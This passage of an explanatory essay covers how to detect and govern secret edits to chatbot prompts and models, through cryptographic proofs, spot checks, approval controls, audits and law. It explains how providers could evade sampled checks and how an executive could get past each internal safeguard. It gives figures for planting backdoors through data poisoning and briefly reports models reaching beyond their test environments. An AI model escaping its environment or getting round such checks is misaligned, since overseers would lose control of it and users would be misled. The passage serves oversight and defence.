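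Each answer's proof shows that the model received the prompt behind the published identifier. After the edit, the provider can't make valid proofs for new answers unless it replaces the identifier 8e2 with 5b7, which lets everyone see that something has changed. Every proof includes this check on the prompt, whichever parts of the calculation are sampled. When Song made a proof with an altered system prompt, the checking program rejected it.

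Like a log of attested software, such an identifier would have revealed that somebody changed Grok's instructions on 14 May 2025. xAI could have shown the old and new prompts only to an auditor instead of publishing them. The commitment would have had to cover the complete text the model received, as Song's does.

The identifier changes whether a company corrects a typo in its prompt or adds a paid advertisement, and it doesn't show which happened. Song deliberately makes a new prompt look the same from outside as new weights, to protect the provider's secrets. If a company edits its prompt every week, people will soon ignore the changes. A short public explanation of each one would help, especially if an auditor compared it with the actual edit. A prompt that has favoured a sponsor since the first day produces no change in the identifier.

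### What spot checks catch and what they miss

Proving or rerunning only part of the work saves a great deal of time. How much protection this gives depends on how much of the work somebody has altered. If a share *s* of the pieces is wrong, a randomly chosen piece is fine with probability 1 − *s*. All of *k* independently chosen pieces are fine with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*, so the chance of finding at least one wrong piece is

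detection = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

Suppose a provider saves money by doing a tenth of the calculation with a cheaper model. A checker who samples 50 pieces of the calculation at random has a 1 − 0.9^50 chance of catching it, or about 99.5%. If someone instead changes one word in a 500-word answer, a checker who samples 105 words has a 1 − 0.998^105 chance of catching the change, or about 19%. Raising that to 95% would take about 1,500 random samples, three times the number of words in the answer, so the checker would do better to check every word once.

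Lim and Yong's largest test shows the same contrast. They divided one run of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, into 163 chunks. The provider commits to the data passing between all the chunks before it knows which ones the checker will choose. It then proves the first and last chunks, which connect the run to the question and the answer, and three others chosen at random. The five proofs took 1,259 seconds to make and 46 seconds to check. The three random choices would find a bad chunk 87.5% of the time if half of the 161 chunks between the first and last were wrong, but only 1.9% of the time if just one were. Reaching a 95% chance of finding that one bad chunk would take 160 separate audits with the same fault present each time.

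If a provider's own data determines which pieces the checker samples, the provider can improve its odds of passing a false run by retrying in private. It prepares the run, sees which pieces come up, and starts again with slightly different data until the samples miss the false part. With GPT-2, one such attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds. At that speed, a provider that had altered a tenth of the work and faced 50 samples would need about 200 attempts on average, or less than three seconds, to get through. The checker can prevent this by supplying a fresh random number after the provider has committed to its data, and by accepting only one commitment for each answer.

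Song also offers a version that works without such a number and allows for an enormous number of secret attempts. It takes 315 samples, 105 from each of three groups: calculations on the input, calculations for the answer, and the choice of each token. The formal guarantee applies only if at least half of a group is wrong. Covering cases where a tenth is wrong would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof. Sampling can still catch smaller changes, with roughly the chance the formula gives, but Song doesn't guarantee it.

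*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check in which the provider reveals only a few committed values, along random paths from the answer back to the question. This cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds, but one check gives much weaker assurance than a full proof. The paper recommends the method for services that answer many questions, where repeated checks make detection more likely, and for providers that would face a penalty if caught.

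These checks are well suited to catching providers who cut costs. A provider has to skip a lot of work in a lot of answers to save much money, so even a modest number of samples will eventually find it. Someone who wants a particular patient to take ibuprofen with warfarin needs to change only one word in one answer, which sampling could easily miss, and may be willing to pay for the full calculation. Song lists small changes to an answer's wording among FlashProve-Next's non-goals.

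Some cost-cutting can also go undetected. In long conversations, much of a model's work is referring back to earlier words, many of which hardly affect the next one. Song estimated that at about 32,000 tokens, a provider who somehow knew in advance which words to ignore could skip 33% to 37% of the work and stay within the limits allowed for rounding. Customers would be paying for calculations that weren't done, but the effect on their answers should be small.

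Because proofs take so much computation, Song suggests making them for no more than about 1% of answers. A single altered answer would then have a 1% chance of being chosen and, if chosen, a 19% chance that the check finds the altered word. The overall chance of detection is about 0.2%, or 1 in 500. An employee who wanted to mislead one judge or one patient could easily accept that risk.

Lim and Yong's design lets a checker request more chunks, up to all of them, after the provider has committed to the data. Random checks could discourage cost-cutting, while a patient who doubts an answer could demand a full check of it. An auditor who has the weights could check the answer with much less computation by rerunning it with the original prompt and seed. For either kind of full check, the provider would have to keep the necessary records long enough, and the patient would first need some reason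 to be suspicious.

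## Rules on who may change an AI system, and who checks

Commitments, attestation and proofs can show that a chatbot's system prompt changed on a particular night, but not whether the person who changed it was allowed to. A company needs rules about who may approve which changes, and somebody has to check that everyone, including the people who run the company, follows them.

### One edit, from proposal to release

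Suppose users complain that a chatbot's answers about medicines contain too many warnings. An engineer proposes a new line for the system prompt: "Keep safety warnings to one short sentence."

In a careful company, only about 20 of 3,000 employees can submit a change to the live prompt, and the software blocks it until someone from another team approves it. This reviewer runs 500 test questions with both versions. The old prompt produces 490 answers that mention the most serious risk, but the new one produces only 430, because the model sometimes uses its one sentence to mention stomach upsets instead of bleeding. The reviewer sends the edit back, and the engineer adds "always name the most serious risk".

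When the reviewer approves the new version, the software logs the exact text, both names, the reason, the test results and the time. The company sends a hash of the whole log to an outside auditor every day, so nobody can quietly alter an old entry.

The edit goes to 1% of users for a day, while staff count how often answers about blood thinners still mention bleeding, and then to everyone. The old prompt stays on file, and whoever is on duty can restore it within minutes without a second signature. Staff should be able to restore only the last approved version this way, since old instructions that came back by accident caused Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. The company also publishes the new line, the date of the change and the reason for it.

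Banerjee and Aarne recommend similar controls for releasing new models. More than one person should authorise each release, someone independent should confirm that the model in use matches the authorised one, and a log should record who approved the model, what they tested and how they intended it to behave. They mention swapped system prompts only in a footnote, although a prompt is much easier to swap than a model. They also suggest planting known bad samples to check that data filters still work. A company could test its reviewers similarly by occasionally submitting a bad edit.

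### How a chief executive could get past each safeguard

Suppose the chief executive wants a different line: "Recommend our sponsor's painkiller first." Limited access doesn't prevent this, because the chief executive can tell one of the 20 employees to submit it.

The second signature works well against a lone employee. If one employee in 100 would go along with a secret edit, the chance that two chosen at random both would is one in 10,000. But this is only true if the two decide independently, and they don't if the same person can fire them both. The choice may not be random either, since the chief executive could pick the reviewer.

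The log is harder to get around, because an outsider holds the hashes. The chief executive could still have someone enter a false reason, such as "more relevant product suggestions", or put the line in software that the log doesn't cover. The chief executive could also skip the trial on 1% of users by calling the edit urgent. If an engineer on duty restored the old prompt, the chief executive could order the engineer to put the new one back. Public notice is probably the easiest safeguard to drop, since users don't expect to hear about a change they don't know about.

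Banerjee and Aarne add that senior leaders may influence the internal reviews meant to restrain them, citing Enron and Theranos as earlier cases of concentrated power without accountability. The law may not deter insiders much either. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has decided whether the main US law against computer crime covers employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

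A board can dismiss a chief executive, but this is a weak check when the chief executive controls most shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. A company could make it harder for a chief executive to override its rules by giving an outsider one of the keys needed to release a prompt, or by having users' apps reject any prompt missing from a public log. The chief executive would then need an outsider's help or have to leave a public record.

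### What providers report about their own controls

Some providers' disclosures cover the protection of model weights. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced that access to model weights would need authorisation from two people and that it had strengthened its change-management procedures. These measures were mainly meant to prevent theft, so readers can learn little from the announcement about who can edit Claude's prompt.

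xAI reported that someone had bypassed its review process to change Grok's prompt in May 2025. OpenAI reported that it had overruled testers who felt something was off about GPT-4o. A rule requiring a second person's approval might have stopped the change to Grok, but it would have helped with GPT-4o only if the testers had been able to block the release. Both accounts come from the companies themselves and were given after users had noticed the problems.

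### Four approaches, none of them mature

Banerjee and Aarne divide the defences into four approaches. *Infrastructure security* prevents unauthorised changes to weights, data and filters, using controls like those above. *Data auditing* removes poisoned text and records where training data came from. *Model auditing* tests the finished model and examines its weights. *AI control* uses people and software to monitor the model in use, limit what it can do and block harmful actions, in case the other defences have failed.

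They judge all four to be significantly underdeveloped, AI control most of all. To illustrate the difficulty of filtering data, they imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and assume that 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, are enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker has to plant about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the total. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a model that large, but the calculation favors the defender by assuming that the filter never removes harmless text.

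Many of these measures also slow engineers down, which discourages companies from adopting them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing knowledge of the data filters among several teams so that no insider understands them all, but they concede that this could make the filters worse and give more power to the few who do see the whole system. They don't expect market incentives to lead companies to fund the necessary work, so they want the US government to organise mock attacks, fund research, help companies share information about threats, and write voluntary security standards.

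They also suggest that government agencies buy AI from several developers and use each system to check the others. Ordinary readers can also compare answers from different companies' chatbots. A second company's chatbot probably doesn't have the same sponsor, though it may have learned from the same slanted text.

### European rules for high-risk systems

None of this helps readers much if a company can ignore it, so it matters whether any law would reveal the line about the sponsor's painkiller.

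Two articles of the European Union's AI Act seem relevant. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 15 requires them to be accurate and to resist attacks such as data poisoning. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the rules for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems built into regulated products have until 2028. The delay became law on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

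Even when the two articles apply, they won't reveal the sponsor's line. A general chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system, even if people ask it about medicines. Article 15's rule on tampering also concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system, so it doesn't cover the chief executive, who is an authorised insider. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the delay doesn't cover the transparency duties for systems that interact directly with people. Those duties require that users know they are talking to a machine, but not what instructions it has.

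The EU's code of practice comes closer, since companies that sign it send the AI Office their system prompt with the report on each model. But the AI Office may not hear about a line added to the prompt a month later.

### State laws about catastrophes

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three as very similar and arguably an emerging national standard. The laws' heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

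The definition of catastrophic risk in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) excludes nearly all ordinary AI answers. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If the sponsor's line led 1,000 patients to take a dangerous painkiller, the harm would almost certainly not count, because bad medical advice isn't on the list.

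Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must include the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but it need not include the system prompt. Adding one line to that prompt would hardly count as a substantial modification requiring a new report.

Of the rules in these laws, the one on incidents comes closest to covering tampering. A critical safety incident includes unauthorised modification of a model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". If an employee secretly retrained the chatbot to play down bleeding and a patient bled as a result, the company would have to tell California within 15 days. It wouldn't have to if the employee had caused the same harm by editing the prompt, because that doesn't change the weights. If the chief executive had ordered the retraining, the company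 could argue that the change was authorised. California also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so the public might never hear about even a reported case.

SB 53 requires something like a public change log for safety frameworks, but not for system prompts. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. A legislature could impose the same duty for system prompts. Companies would probably object that they edit prompts far more often than safety frameworks, but prompt edits are also much easier to publish.

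New York's final law gives the state quicker notice of incidents, within 72 hours. However, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections from the bill.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

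The auditor checks compliance with the rules on catastrophic risk, and so could find the sponsor's line and have no reason to report it. The auditor must also assess the company's "internal controls", a term the law leaves largely undefined, according to DLA Piper. A thorough auditor might take the term to include control over prompts. But the developer decides what to redact from the report to protect its trade secrets, and DLA Piper found nothing in the law that explicitly entitles any state body to the unredacted version.

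### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

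According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim for the board committee to meet by the end of January. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method.

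The accord mainly concerns cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. Infosecurity Magazine links the last concern to incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments. The accord's wording, "areas like cybersecurity", allows other subjects, so a company could ask its auditor to look for secret edits.

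But the auditor's task is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", a phrase that The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes from the document. If the chief executive intended the chatbot to recommend the sponsor's painkiller, doing so would meet that standard. An audit could find a problem only by comparing the chatbot's behavior with what the company tells its users.

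### What financial audit can and can't teach

The accord's layers resemble the internal controls, outside auditors and board committee that large companies use to check their accounts. Illinois also borrows from accounting, requiring audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards". AI auditors are only starting to develop such standards, which accountants have had a long time to work out. AI auditors also have no outside record of what a fair chatbot answer would be, whereas an accountant can compare a company's records with its bank's.

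Changes to prompts are an exception, because the comparison works well for them. An auditor can hash the prompt that was live on a given day and check that the log contains a matching approval. Comparing hashes takes very little computation, so the auditor can check every version instead of a sample, and would find even an unapproved prompt that ran for a single day. The auditor needs a reliable record of what ran, such as attestation from the servers, because a company that hides an edit won't hand over the edited prompt.

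Enron also had outside auditors, and they approved its accounts for years. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason not to offend the client. The Illinois rules on payment reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the developer still chooses the auditor.

### Consumer law and hidden payment

Consumer law covers ordinary answers, including ones that cause no physical harm. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against business practices, including omissions, that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Secretly taking payment to recommend a painkiller fits that description well, especially if the company has promised that advertisers don't influence its answers. EU law specifically bans paid placement in search results without clear disclosure, and this ban may also cover chatbots that search for products.

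Consumer law is less suited to dealing with political slant. A reader who gets a skewed answer about an election hasn't necessarily bought anything because of it. A regulator would have a better case if the company had sold subscriptions by advertising its chatbot as neutral. But the regulator would then have to prove that the chatbot wasn't neutral, and people disagree about what neutral means.

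These laws are also better suited to punishing secret edits than to uncovering them. Companies don't have to send their prompts to the Federal Trade Commission, so an investigation usually needs a complaint, a news report or a tip. Users can't complain about a prompt line they have never seen, so the tip would probably have to come from an employee.

### Who can safely report an edit

California and Illinois forbid AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers, but the protection is narrow. The Illinois text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting either a violation of the act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who saw the sponsor's line in the prompt would probably meet neither condition.

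Older, broader laws may help. According to the summary attached to SB 53, California already protected employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. A hidden advertisement may well break consumer law, so an engineer in California who reported it to the authorities would have a good claim to protection. A hidden line favouring a political party might be legal, so reporting it would be much riskier for the engineer. As a result, the edits that matter most to voters may go unreported.

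Illinois addresses one way an executive could silence a complaint. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but they don't have to tell an officer who is accused of wrongdoing. California also requires an anonymous channel. Companies could voluntarily open these channels to all staff and to reports about any undisclosed change to answers.

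Banerjee and Aarne observe that news networks already enforce editorial policies, and that the line between "editorial standards" and "enforced loyalty" is blurred in human organisations. They think autonomous AI could erase it. A newspaper owner who wants every article to favour a sponsor has to get dozens of reporters and editors to go along, and any of them can resign, object or tell a rival paper. A chief executive who wants the same from a chatbot may need only one person to add the instruction to its prompt and another to approve it. Newspapers can protect their editors from the owner by contract or custom. The staff who approve prompts could have similar protection, such as a rule that only the board can dismiss them.

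### Should anyone be able to change it?

A company could go further and lock everyone out for a year. It would run the model and its prompt on attested hardware, publish the measurement (a cryptographic hash of what is loaded), and have users' apps reject anything that doesn't match. An order from the chief executive to change the model or prompt would then have no effect, and advertisers and governments would have less reason to press for a change the company couldn't make. This is the best argument for locking people out, because every other safeguard depends on somebody refusing to cooperate with tampering.

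But the lock would also stop repairs. If the chatbot failed to warn about bleeding, it would keep omitting the warning for a year. If doctors discovered that a common antibiotic was dangerous with warfarin, a locked model might find the news through a web search, but its training and instructions could still favour the old advice. A model that encouraged people to harm themselves would keep doing so unless the company shut it down, whereas OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery within hours by editing the prompt. The lock would also preserve any backdoor that someone had already planted.

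Court orders are harder to judge. If a chatbot kept falsely stating that a pharmacist had been convicted of fraud, and a judge ordered the company to stop it, most people would want the company to be able to obey. But a court in Ankara used the same kind of power to block Grok posts that it considered insulting to Turkey's president. A lock on changes to the system would either allow both kinds of order to be carried out or prevent both.

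Some errors can be corrected without changing the system for everybody. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mostly about this kind of correction, in which the person using a high-risk system can disregard or reverse its output. A pharmacist who rejects a chatbot's bad answer protects the patient but leaves the chatbot unchanged. This works only if the user recognises the mistake, and a patient at home often won't.

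The stronger case seems to be for letting people keep correcting AI systems while making the corrections hard to hide. Any widely used chatbot will need repairs, and no test before release will find every fault. The danger of secret edits comes mainly from their secrecy. A company could publish routine edits 48 hours before they take effect. It could make emergency edits immediately, but these would expire after three days unless a second person approved them and the company published them.

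Executives might then call every edit an emergency, so the company would also have to publish how many emergency edits it made and let an auditor read them all. Sometimes the text has to stay secret for a while, for example because it describes a weakness attackers could use. The company could publish a commitment to the text immediately and reveal the text after fixing the weakness. If a court forbade the company to reveal an order, the commitment would still show that something had changed, unless the court also forbade publishing the commitment.
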